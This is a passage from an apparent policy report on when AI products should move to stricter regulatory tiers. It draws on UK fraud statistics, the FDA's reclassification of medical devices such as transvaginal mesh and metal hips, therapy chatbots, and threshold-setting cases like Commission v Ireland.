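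By contrast, losses from scams in which victims approve the payment rose by 19 per cent in 2025 and cases by only 7 per cent, so the average loss per case grew from about £2,090 to £2,320. Investment scams made up the largest share, with record losses of £221.5 million. Many of those scams probably began in earlier years, because UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and people can take years to realise that an investment was fake.

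The trend changed again in the first half of 2026, when total losses were 8 per cent higher than in the same period of 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from payments that victims approved rose by 22 per cent to £316 million, and cases rose by 25 per cent. In advance fee fraud, where people pay a small sum to obtain a larger one that never comes, the number of cases more than doubled while losses rose by 73 per cent. Cases rising faster than losses is what one would expect if attempts became cheaper. Identity crime is growing as well. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database between January and June, a record for the first half of a year.

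Six months is a short time, and other changes, such as more advertising by fraudsters or better reporting by banks, could produce the same pattern. Still, the figures for 2026 fit the theory of cheap attempts better than any earlier figures do.

### Banks use AI too

Banks have used machine learning against fraud since long before chatbots. Their software compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and stops those that look wrong. Newer systems also examine how people type or move through an app, so they can detect a thief who has the right password. AI makes it cheaper to check a payment as well as to attempt a fraud.

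UK Finance's figures on unauthorised fraud, in which criminals take money without the customer's approval, show how well banks have kept up. Attempted fraud in this table is the amount banks stopped plus the amount criminals took.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | £1,961 million | £2,254 million | £2,384 million |
| Stopped | £1,252 million | £1,510 million | £1,681 million |
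| Lost | £709 million | £744 million | £703 million |
| Share stopped | 64% | 67% | 70% |

Fraud attempts grew by 22 per cent in two years, but losses fell slightly. UK Finance doesn't separate the contribution of AI from that of passcodes, staff training and police work, so these figures reflect the combined effect of all the defences.

Losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53 per cent in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest figure on record. They fell even though many banks identify callers by their voices, a method people have long expected voice cloning to defeat. UK Finance still considers voice recognition effective, though it adds that fewer people now bank by telephone.

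Banks have more trouble stopping fraud when the real customer wants to make the payment. The password, the device and the typing are all genuine, and victims who trust a fake investment adviser tend to ignore warnings. The fraud detection company BioCatch counted 62 per cent more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025 than in 2024. BioCatch sells protection against such scams, and its count covers only some banks. But confirmed cases rose by only 7 per cent, so if attempts rose similarly elsewhere, a much smaller share of them succeeded than in 2024.

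The rise in payments that customers were tricked into approving does not necessarily contradict the Payment Systems Regulator's evaluation of mandatory refunds, because UK Finance also counts transfers abroad and scams against larger companies, which the refund rule does not cover. Some fraud has probably moved to where banks' defences are weakest. In the first half of 2026, unauthorised cases fell by 17 per cent, while scams in which customers approved the payment multiplied.

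Defences would have to improve a great deal to offset much cheaper attempts. In the first example, an attempt was worth €0.05 and cost €0.01, so banks would have to stop four out of five of the frauds that now succeed before such attempts stopped paying. Companies whose services fraudsters use earlier in the fraud could help. In a trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a large online platform, and the platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent advertisements. Potential victims can also use AI. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to commit them.

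### How large AI's share would have to be

Moving a tool to a higher tier because of fraud makes economic sense if the fraud it prevents is worth more than the new duties cost. The share of losses that AI must cause for this to be true is:

required share = yearly cost of the duties ÷ (total losses × share of AI-caused losses that the duties prevent)

The next table applies this to Britain's £1.28 billion of losses in 2025. The costs and the rates of prevention are assumptions.

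| Yearly cost of the duties | Duties prevent 50% | Duties prevent 20% | Duties prevent 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 1.6% | 3.9% | 16% |
| £50 million | 7.8% | 20% | 78% |
| £250 million | 39% | 98% | Impossible |

If AI caused 4.3 per cent of British losses, the same share that the FBI links to AI, a duty costing £10 million would be worthwhile if it prevented at least a fifth of the AI-caused losses. A duty costing £50 million would not be worthwhile even if it prevented half of them. Requiring human oversight of a widely used writing assistant would almost certainly not be worthwhile, because it could cost business customers hundreds of millions of euros a year, based on the Commission's estimates. A consent check in voice-cloning software might be, because it is cheap and affects few honest users.

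Official totals exclude unreported fraud and the distress of victims. If true losses were four times as high as reported, every percentage in the table would fall to a quarter of its current value. The share of losses that a duty prevents matters just as much, and it will be small if criminals can easily switch to a free model.

The relevant figure is the share of fraud that AI causes, which no agency measures. Even a perfect count of frauds in which criminals used AI would not provide it, because a fraudster who uses ChatGPT to correct his grammar might have stolen the same amount without it.

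Researchers could get better evidence on whether AI adds to fraud by comparing losses in countries with different languages. Workers in scam compounds use AI to write fluently in languages such as Arabic, Italian and Portuguese. If AI adds to fraud, losses should have grown faster since 2023 in countries whose languages few fraudsters knew than in countries whose languages they could already write well. Researchers would have to allow for differences in banking rules and in how readily victims go to the police.

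When a voice-cloning service introduces a consent check, investigators could count cloned-voice scams before and after, and see how many reappear with voices from other tools. That would measure how much fraud a duty on the toolmaker prevents. Police could also send samples of scam messages to the large AI companies, which could search their records for the accounts that produced them. This would show whether a few services account for most of the fraud, but it would require strict limits on access to private conversations and would miss messages written with free models.

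Regulators also need to count attempts, because losses can rise either when fraud becomes cheaper or when it becomes more persuasive. Telephone companies, email providers and banks already block scams in large numbers. If they published monthly figures for attempts, replies and payments by type of scam, regulators could better distinguish the two causes. More attempts at the same success rate would suggest that fraud had become cheaper, while a rising success rate would suggest that scams had become more convincing or that defences had weakened.

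## How long reclassification takes: medical devices

Better figures on fraud or elections would help only if regulators acted on them in time. The Commission has completed just one annual review of the AI Act's lists, which is too little to judge by, but medical devices have a much longer record. American regulators have classified them by intended use since 1976 and have moved device types up or down as evidence arrived. Regulators took more than seven years from the first official warning to move surgical mesh, which injured thousands of women, to the highest class.

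### Clearance by similarity

Of the three American device classes, only Class III requires a manufacturer to prove that the device itself is safe and effective. For Class II, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can write special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test or warning, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Manufacturers in every class must report injuries unless the FDA exempts them.

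Most Class II devices that need a review go through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer names a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new one is as safe and effective. If the two have the same intended use and differ little in technology, the FDA can clear the new device without a clinical trial. This avoids a lot of unnecessary testing for minor changes, such as new armrests on a wheelchair. But the predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Each review compares a device only with its predicate, so nobody has to compare the latest device with the first.

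In 2011, Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA had decided that the fault could cause serious health problems or death. Manufacturers had brought 80 of these devices (71 per cent) to market through 510(k) and 21 (19 per cent) through full approval. Another 8 were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the FDA was letting too many potentially life-threatening devices through the easier route.

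Their figures do not show that a typical 510(k) device is more dangerous than an approved one. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year and approves only a few dozen new Class III devices. If it had cleared 15,000 and approved 200 over the five years, the 80 recalls would equal about 0.5 per cent of clearances and the 21 recalls about 10 per cent of approvals. The comparison is crude because many of the recalled devices were older. But the pattern resembles Rose's figures on Down's syndrome, where the low-risk group had most of the cases because it was so large. Some recalls were also for manufacturing faults, which a trial before the first sale would not have revealed.

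### What a trial without injuries can rule out

Even a good trial can miss a rare injury. Suppose a company tests an implant on 300 patients and none of them is hurt. If the true rate of injury were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the company can therefore rule out rates above 1 per cent but not lower ones. For a trial of n patients without an injury, the limit is approximately:

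highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article entitled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Patients in the trial, none injured | Highest plausible rate | Injuries at that rate among 100,000 later patients |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
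| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The rule applies only to injuries that appear during the trial. If an implant tends to fail in its fifth year, a one-year trial will miss the problem however many patients take part. Doctors also have to recognise that the implant caused the injury, which is difficult if the symptom is common, such as back pain. Regulators therefore rely on post-market surveillance, the collection of evidence on a product's harms after it goes on sale, and on their power to reclassify the device if the evidence shows serious harm.

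### Transvaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or rectum drops and presses into the vagina. A surgeon can repair this with the patient's own tissue or reinforce the repair with a synthetic mesh. According to *The mesh mess, enmeshed in controversy* (2019), the FDA put the first mesh products for prolapse and for stress incontinence (leaking urine when coughing or exercising) in Class II in the 1990s, as substantially equivalent to the mesh surgeons had long used for hernias. The FDA later cleared more than 150 devices for such operations.

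The dates below come mostly from the FDA's own record.

| Date | Event | Time since first warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FDA clears the first mesh made specifically for prolapse | – |
| October 2008 | First warning, after more than 1,000 reports of complications in three years | 0 |
| July 2011 | Second, stronger warning | 2 years 9 months |
| September 2011 | Advisory panel meets and FDA considers Class III | 2 years 11 months |
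| January 2012 | FDA orders manufacturers to study safety | 3 years 2 months |
| April 2014 | FDA proposes Class III for transvaginal prolapse mesh | 5 years 6 months |
| January 2016 | The move to Class III becomes final | 7 years 2 months |
| July 2018 | Deadline for manufacturers to apply for approval | 9 years 8 months |
| April 2019 | FDA rejects the last applications and stops sales | 10 years 6 months |

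The FDA's first warning about transvaginal mesh, which called complications rare, did not reduce its use. *Use of Transvaginal Mesh Fell After Strongly-Worded FDA Safety Alert, Study Finds* (Mezher, 2016) reports that the share of prolapse operations using mesh in New York rose from 21 per cent in 2008 to 30 per cent in 2011. In 2011 the agency announced that serious complications were "not rare", as documented in *FDA Archived Material on Pelvic Mesh* by the campaign site Mesh Medical Device News Desk. By 2013 the share had fallen to 23 per cent.

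Injury reports captured only a small part of the harm caused by mesh. The FDA received more than 1,500 reports about prolapse mesh from 2008 to 2010, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen's *Banning sales of surgical mesh*. By 2010, American surgeons were performing about 75,000 of these operations a year. At that rate, there would have been about one report for every 150 operations. But studies of patients found that the mesh wore through the wall of the vagina within a year in about 10 per cent of women. More than half of the women whose synthetic mesh wore through needed surgery to remove some of it.

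The reports later multiplied, partly because of the publicity. An FDA search found 11,274 reports from January 2008 to October 2018, including 10,391 of serious injuries and 77 of deaths, according to RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation. More than a third (3,881) arrived in 2013, a peak the agency attributed to regulatory action. An official who waited for a certain number of reports would therefore have been responding to publicity as well as injuries.

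### A harm that a small trial would have found

Widespread use of mesh revealed its harm but did not create it, because each woman's risk of injury was the same however many others received the mesh. With an injury rate of 10 per cent, a trial that followed 30 women for a year would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one case. Clearance by similarity had not required such a trial, so the FDA learned of the problem from thousands of patients.

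This limits what AI regulators can learn from mesh. Mesh is a good precedent for a fault in one product, such as a chatbot that sometimes encourages self-harm, because testers can look for that before release. It applies poorly to the twelve chatbots that together decide an election, since testing any one of them would not reveal the harm. It also doesn't show what to do about the €20 scam, where the harm to each person is small even when measured well.

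Mesh injuries were severe, and each had an identifiable patient, surgeon and product. Officials would probably need longer than they did for mesh to establish a harm that nobody can trace to a single product.

### Where the years went

The FDA can start a reclassification itself or in response to a petition, but it needs new information about the device, which can include a new analysis of data it already had. It must publish a proposed order with the scientific evidence, hold an advisory panel meeting and consider public comments before it issues a final order. Until July 2012 it had to reclassify devices by regulation, a slower process that Congress then replaced with administrative orders, according to the FDA's *515 Program Initiative*.

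For mesh, the longest stage was the 31 months between the panel meeting and the proposal. The final order came 20 months later. Manufacturers then had 30 months to submit their applications and could keep selling mesh in the meantime. The FDA took another nine months to reject the last of the applications, and only in that stage did it examine individual products in detail. Public Citizen had asked for a ban in 2011, but the agency refused in 2014 because it did not consider one warranted.

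The 2012 study orders affected the market sooner than reclassification did. By February 2013, the FDA had issued 95 orders to 34 manufacturers of prolapse mesh. Many stopped selling the mesh instead of paying for the studies, while it was still in Class II. The agency suspected that this was why injury reports fell after 2013. A regulator can therefore impose a specific duty, such as a study, before it decides on the tier.

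In the studies that manufacturers did complete, published in 2021 and 2022, the last products from Boston Scientific and Coloplast worked about as well after three years as repairs without mesh, and were about as safe. The FDA still considers the risks of mesh greater than its benefits, because mesh can wear through tissue, an injury that a repair without mesh cannot cause. Its advisers had said in 2019 that mesh should work better than the alternative to justify its use. The results show that a type of product can improve while officials are still deciding how to classify it. They do not show that the earlier products were safe, since the companies had changed their designs over the years.

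Classifying by intended use also let the FDA reclassify only the mesh that surgeons insert through the vagina to treat prolapse. Mesh inserted through the abdomen stayed in Class II, as did slings for incontinence, which caused fewer complications. In 2024 the agency reviewed 30 trials of a newer type of sling and found it comparable to the conventional one. A rule based on the number of patients would have treated all these products alike.

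### Hips and breast implants

Metal-on-metal hips were correctly placed in Class III from the beginning, but for decades the requirements of that class did not apply to them. The 1976 law let manufacturers of Class III device types that were already on sale keep using 510(k) until the FDA called for full applications. In 2009, 33 years after the law, the FDA had still not taken final action on 26 of the 170 types on its original list.

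DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR XL hip in the United States through 510(k) in 2005. The ball and socket were both metal, and as they rubbed together they released particles that could damage bone and muscle. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced the hip's predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. The FDA did not require full applications for metal-on-metal total hips until February 2016, when few surgeons still used them.

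DePuy acted on figures from the joint registry of England and Wales, which showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. A registry records each joint that surgeons implant and each one they replace, so officials can calculate a failure rate. They could not calculate one from the mesh reports, which covered only some injuries and no successful operations.

The EU moved such products to a higher class earlier. In 2003 it raised breast implants from Class IIb to Class III, the highest of its four device classes, and in 2005 it did the same for hip, knee and shoulder replacements. Manufacturers of joints already on sale had until 2009 or 2010 to get them reassessed. The ASR hip stayed on the European market for most of that period.

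Putting breast implants in the strictest class also did not stop the French company Poly Implant Prothèse from filling them with cheap industrial silicone. French authorities intervened in March 2010, by which time roughly 300,000 women had the implants. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had inspected the factory eight times in ten years, but it always announced its visits and never caught the manufacturer using the wrong material.

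### Moves to a lower class

The FDA also moves devices to a lower class when experience shows that less strict requirements are enough. In November 2021 it moved several hepatitis C tests from Class III to Class II. After years of the tests' use, the agency knew how they fail and could write special controls to address those failures. In November 2025 it proposed the same change for a group of genetic tests that help doctors choose cancer drugs. Under the proposal, manufacturers of new versions could show similarity to an existing test instead of applying for full approval.

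Reclassification can also take decades. In 1979, the FDA put machines for electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression with electric current, in Class III. It moved them to Class II in December 2018, but only for catatonia and severe depression in certain patients. Other uses stayed in Class III and required full approval. As with mesh, the FDA split one technology between two classes because its uses carried different risks.

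An agency can lighten duties much faster by changing its enforcement policy than by reclassifying a device. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would exercise less oversight of some wellness products, including ones that measure blood pressure or blood glucose, and of some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to doctors (National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026)). It did this through two guidance documents, without a reclassification order. A company can lose this kind of relief as quickly as it gained it, but for products already in use the effect is similar to that of a lower tier.

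The European Commission proposed a broader reduction in December 2025 as part of a revision of EU device law. Under the current rule, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in Class IIa, so an outside body must check it. Under the proposed rule, software would start in Class I, where manufacturers can generally certify it themselves, and move up depending on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences treatment. The European Parliament and the Council must adopt the proposal before it takes effect.

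Software that moved down to Class I under such a change would also leave the AI Act's high-risk tier, because the Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body must check it. The proposal would separately remove devices from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. An error in the device class would then matter more, because no second set of duties would make up for it. Supporters can argue, however, that companies should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws.

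### Chatbots that people use for therapy

Many people use chatbots for purposes the provider has not stated. In one survey, nearly a quarter of language model users had used a model for their mental health, according to MedTech Dive, a device industry news site. The same model would be a medical device under American law if a company sold it as a treatment for depression.

The best public figures on such use come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of three problems. The numbers in the last column are those shares of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had announced earlier that month.

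| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The numbers cannot be added together, because some people show more than one sign. They are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system finds 400 of them but wrongly flags 300 others. It would report the published figure of 0.07 per cent, though three in seven of the people it flagged would show no such signs. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

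More importantly, these figures measure how many users are in distress, not how many the chatbot harms. In any group of 800 million people, many will be thinking about suicide, and some of them may be better off for having talked to ChatGPT. To estimate the harm, an official would need to know how often the chatbot responds badly and what happens to the user afterwards. If 1 per cent of the 1.2 million people with suicidal plans received a dangerous answer, that would be 12,000 people a week, but nobody has published the true percentage.

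OpenAI published results on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. In those about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the version from two months earlier. In those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27 to 92 per cent. Failures are much less common in ordinary use than in these tests. The clinicians who judged some of the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so it is uncertain what counts as a good answer.

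The results support both sides of the argument about speed. A company can correct a chatbot for all its users within weeks, whereas a surgeon has to operate on each patient to remove a mesh. But the version that scored 27 per cent was already the default for hundreds of millions of people, and no regulator had required OpenAI to test it on such conversations before release.

### The FDA's position

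American law defines a device by its intended use, which means the objective intent of the company responsible for it. The FDA can infer that intent from the product's design and distribution as well as from the company's claims. An app that imitates a course of therapy for depression could therefore be a device even if the company denies it in the terms of service. Medical intent is harder to establish for a general chatbot, because the company can truthfully say it built the product to answer questions about everything.

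Most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products without FDA review. By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, none of which used AI. It also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping technique for moments of anxiety.

The agency's advisers met that month to discuss AI therapists. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that they considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. They wanted well-controlled trials, a plan for emergencies, and monitoring to ensure that the product's function did not drift from its intended use. But the chair had said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting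 Brief Summary* (2025). The advisers therefore set demanding conditions for a device that a doctor would prescribe to selected patients, and left aside the chatbots that anyone can already use for the same purpose.

Little had changed by September 2026. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI, and that commercial chatbots remained outside its oversight. Guidance on evidence for digital mental-health devices was still in preparation. A pilot programme lets some companies collect data on patients without prior authorisation. One of these companies, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

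In August the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in devices. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's page on the paper, stresses that it does not change any policy. The agency received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely (RAPS's *GenAI*).

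Monitoring could work better for chatbots than it did for mesh. The FDA had to wait for someone to report an injury, while a chatbot company has records of the conversations that went wrong and how many took place in total, so it could calculate a failure rate every month, as a joint registry does every year. But the company usually does not learn what happened to the user, and it has an interest in reporting a low rate. An outside body would have to check the company's method and, with users' permission, follow some of them over time.

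### The Commission's decision to wait

In the EU, a chatbot whose provider markets it for a specific mental illness would probably be a medical device. During the first annual review of the AI Act's lists, one member state asked the European Commission to consider high-risk status for chatbots not marketed this way. The Commission replied that the most harmful of these might fall under the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation, and that those designed to recognise emotions are already high-risk. It accepted that most of the rest do not fit any use in Annex III. It decided to see how the existing rules, including the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI system, work in practice before considering an amendment.

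In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026) objects that these chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe yet remain outside the high-risk tier. A few deaths do not establish a rate, and the Commission can fairly ask how the harm compares with that of uses already on the list. But the most important comparison is between people who used a chatbot and similar people who did not, because a helpline or a friend can also fail someone in a crisis. The Commission did not announce a study to make this comparison.

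It expects to collect more evidence in the coming years, especially once the high-risk rules apply. That will be of limited help, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems and most therapy chatbots are not in that tier, so their providers will not have to file such reports. The FDA, by contrast, received injury reports on mesh while it was in the lower class, because American manufacturers have to report serious injuries for Class II devices too.

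ChatGPT will be a partial exception once the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess the chatbot's effects on mental well-being. But a smaller companion app will not have this duty, even if most of its users turn to it for emotional support.

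## What should set off a reclassification

A reclassification needs a trigger, which is the event, number or finding that sets it off. Triggers differ in what evidence they require and who must supply it, as four revisions described earlier illustrate.

| Revision | Trigger | Evidence | Time taken | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transvaginal mesh moves to Class III | Injury reports | Over 1,000 reports in three years, then studies of patients | 7 years 2 months from first warning to final order | On the FDA to justify the move, then on manufacturers to prove each product safe and effective |
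| Governments limit CFCs | A scientific paper, then ozone loss over Antarctica | Chemistry, then measurements of the ozone layer | 13 years from the paper to the Montreal Protocol | On scientists and governments who wanted limits |
| EU bans tools for sexual deepfakes | Spread of "nudification" apps from 2024 | Widespread use and severe harm to each victim | About 2 years | On nobody formally, since legislators needed only a majority |
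| ChatGPT enters the top tier of the Digital Services Act | A published user count above 45 million | OpenAI's own figures | 10 months from first public report to designation | On the Commission to show that ChatGPT was a search engine, but not that it did harm |

The times are only roughly comparable because each is measured from a different kind of event. Still, the quickest revision was the only one with a trigger unrelated to harm. The Commission has acted even faster when the type of service was clearer. The online shop Shein reported 108 million EU users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

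The four revisions in the table all eventually happened. The table leaves out products that officials should have moved but never did, so the usual delay is probably longer than in these four cases.

### What delay costs

Suppose a product does harm at a rate of €1 million a month when it goes on sale, and the rate doubles every six months. If officials stop the harm completely after T months, the total by then, in millions of euros, is:

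total harm = (6 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T ÷ 6) − 1)

| Months until officials act | Harm per month by then | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | €2 million | €9 million |
| 12 | €4 million | €26 million |
| 24 | €16 million | €130 million |
| 36 | €64 million | €545 million |

Reviewing a product after 24 months instead of six allows about €121 million more harm. Over half of the 24-month total of €130 million occurs in the last six months. If harm stayed at €1 million a month, the total would be only €24 million, so a fixed review date suits stable products much better than fast-growing ones.

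Officials who act early have less evidence and will sometimes burden a harmless product. In this example, acting at six months is worthwhile if:

chance that the product is harmful × €121 million > cost of the duties over the extra 18 months

If the duties cost €30 million over that period, the chance has to be about 25 per cent, so officials could be wrong nearly three times out of four and still do more good than harm. At €100 million, the chance has to be 83 per cent. Human oversight of the widely used writing assistant described earlier would cost at least €375 million over 18 months, so early action would cost more than it saved even if officials were certain of the harm. If the duties stop only half the harm, rather than all of it as assumed here, the required chance doubles.

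How early a trigger should operate therefore depends on how burdensome the resulting duty is, since only a light duty can start on weak evidence.

### What to count

A regulator can count users, uses, incidents, losses or capabilities. User counts are available first, but they are less precise than they look. According to the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users in the EU, which barely puts it in the top tier, and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in.

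The fashion shop Zalando went to court over how its users were counted. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the part for other sellers counts as an online platform. Zalando used the value of sales to estimate that part's audience at around 30 million people a month. But it could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen other sellers' goods, so the EU's General Court held that the Commission could count them all (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025). Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and that the lack of a common counting method leads to uneven application of the law.

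Under the ruling, uncertainty counts against the company that holds the data, which gives companies a reason to measure. This could be unfair to a chatbot provider that keeps few records in order to protect its users' privacy.

In some cases, the number of uses reflects the harm better than the number of users does. A chatbot with 10 million users who each hold 300 conversations a year has six times as many conversations as one with 50 million users who each hold ten. The number of conversations matters more for bad answers about self-harm, but the number of people may matter more for covert political persuasion, judging by the eight-week experiment described earlier.

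Capability tests can warn officials before anyone has used a product, but they do not measure how much harm people will do with it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a group at Oxford University, proposes tiers based on expected harm instead. A developer would estimate the chance and severity of each harm, taking into account who might misuse the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Where numerical estimates would be too uncertain, the developer would work through representative scenarios. Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks a good candidate for numerical estimates, but they think damage to the information environment is inherently hard to quantify, which is a problem for any trigger based on harm to elections.

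The next comparison uses an invented voice-cloning app. The app starts with 5 million monthly users, and fraudsters initially use it to steal €1 million a month. Both figures double every six months. Each victim loses €1,000. The app accounts for a quarter of all losses from voice-cloning fraud, and losses from other tools grow at the same rate.

| Trigger | Months until the app reaches it | Losses from the app by then |
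|---|---|---|
| 45 million monthly users | 19 | €69 million |
| 100 incident reports, if one victim in 500 reports the app | 17 | €50 million |
| 100 incident reports, if one victim in 5,000 reports the app | 35 | €500 million |
| €10 million a month in losses from all cloned voices, with each estimate six months late | 14 | €35 million |

The order depends on the thresholds, which are arbitrary. A threshold of 10 million users would trigger a reclassification after six months and €9 million of losses, but it would also cover many more harmless apps.

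Suppose a rival app has just as many users but checks that every speaker has consented, and fraudsters avoid it. The incident count distinguishes the two apps where the user count does not, but its speed depends almost entirely on how many victims know which app the criminal used. The pooled estimate is fairly quick and can be made without identifying the app, so it can justify an inquiry into voice cloning but not a duty on one company. A regulator could first use a user count to decide who must keep records, then pooled losses to open an inquiry, and then incidents to find the products responsible.

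### Splitting and the Irish bogs

A threshold applied to each company separately misses harm that many companies cause together, and it rewards a company for splitting one product into several. The EU's highest court dealt with both problems in Commission v Ireland, a case about Irish land.

EU law required an environmental assessment before authorities approved any project likely to have significant effects. For several types of project, member states could set thresholds for which ones needed assessment. Ireland generally exempted new forests of up to 70 hectares, peat extraction below 50 hectares and land reclamation below 100. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) reports that nobody had ever assessed a peat extraction project, although the Commission counted at least 49 companies in the business and machines had made small-scale extraction far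 more intensive. It also describes a survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in rare plants and ancient remains, which found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, or about four hectares each.

The court ruled against Ireland on two grounds. Ireland had considered only the size of projects, although a small one can do serious damage in a sensitive place. It had also failed to stop developers from avoiding assessment by splitting projects. A member state may exempt a whole type of project only if all the exempted projects, viewed together, are unlikely to have significant effects.

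Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved any abuse of the thresholds. The court answered that the fault was in the wording of the law, so the Commission did not have to wait for it to cause damage. Clonfinane bog illustrates the danger of waiting. A company began extracting peat there in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, and by the time anyone asked about an assessment, in 1996, the site had grown past the threshold.

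The Commission lost on its largest example, intensive sheep farming, which it argued had seriously degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The court accepted that unrestrained growth in sheep farming might harm the environment, but found that the Commission had not shown that grazing sheep was a "project". As with ChatGPT, the legal category had to be settled before the size of the problem could matter.

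In a later case on Salzburg airport, the court held that where a threshold is unlawful, authorities must still examine whether a project is likely to have significant effects (reported in WLR Daily's *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013)). Both rulings interpret one environmental directive and limit what member states may do under it. They do not make the thresholds in the EU's own AI Act unlawful. But a legislator could borrow the court's test and ask whether all the products below a threshold are harmless taken together.

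Adding up users across one company or one model would not cover unrelated companies, so they need a different rule. Suppose the individual threshold were 45 million users, but fell to 10 million once all services of the same kind together had 200 million. The twelve chatbots with 40 million users each would then all be covered, while a newcomer with 9 million would not. A company could object that its duties had grown because of its rivals' success, which would be a strong objection to an expensive duty but a weak one to a duty to keep records.

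Caputo and colleagues write that discussion of risk management for the most advanced models has focused on the procedures of individual companies, but "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". They want companies to measure risk in a standard way, so that governments can calculate the total and each company's share.

### Why a low tier produces little evidence

Article 73 of the AI Act requires serious incidents with high-risk systems to be reported. This duty begins with the other duties for that tier, in December 2027 at the earliest, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. Providers of models with systemic risk have a separate reporting template. The AI Act imposes no such duty for a product outside both tiers, even if it causes the same injuries.

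Unequal reporting duties can make a wrong classification look right. Suppose a high-risk system and a low-tier one each injure 1,000 people a year. The first system's provider reports 400 cases because it has to, while only ten cases involving the second reach the newspapers. An official who compared these counts would conclude that the first system was 40 times as dangerous and that the existing tiers were about right.

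Wider use of the same reports would still miss some aggregate harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one with grave consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. A loss of €20 would probably not qualify, no matter how many people suffered it.

One remedy is light reporting for every widely used system, whatever its tier. There is a precedent in the Digital Services Act, which requires services to publish user counts every six months, even if they fall below its threshold, and lets authorities ask how a company calculated its figure. A similar rule for AI might require companies to report the number of users, the number of uses, and complaints by type for any system with more than a million EU users. If 500 systems qualified and reporting cost €20,000 a year for each, the total would be €10 million a year. That would be worth paying if, once every 12 years, the reports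 let officials act on a product like the one in the delay example after 6 months instead of 24.

A company can keep its complaint figures low by making it hard to complain, so outsiders need some access of their own. From January 2027, approved researchers can request data from OpenAI. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using approved access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But these rights apply only to services in the top tier, so researchers cannot use them to discover that a smaller service belongs there. Researchers can also learn little about a chatbot from publicly accessible data, because most of its conversations are private.

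Regulators could fill part of this gap by sampling. Suppose a country has 3,000 low-tier AI products, and inspectors examine 30 of them at random every year. If three belong in a higher tier, the best estimate for the whole country is 300, with a plausible range from about 60 to 800. This estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on complaints or headlines. Inspectors could also sample conversations, with strict protection for users. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten examples of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. For harms as rare as Product B's, inspectors would have to sample only conversations on the relevant subject.

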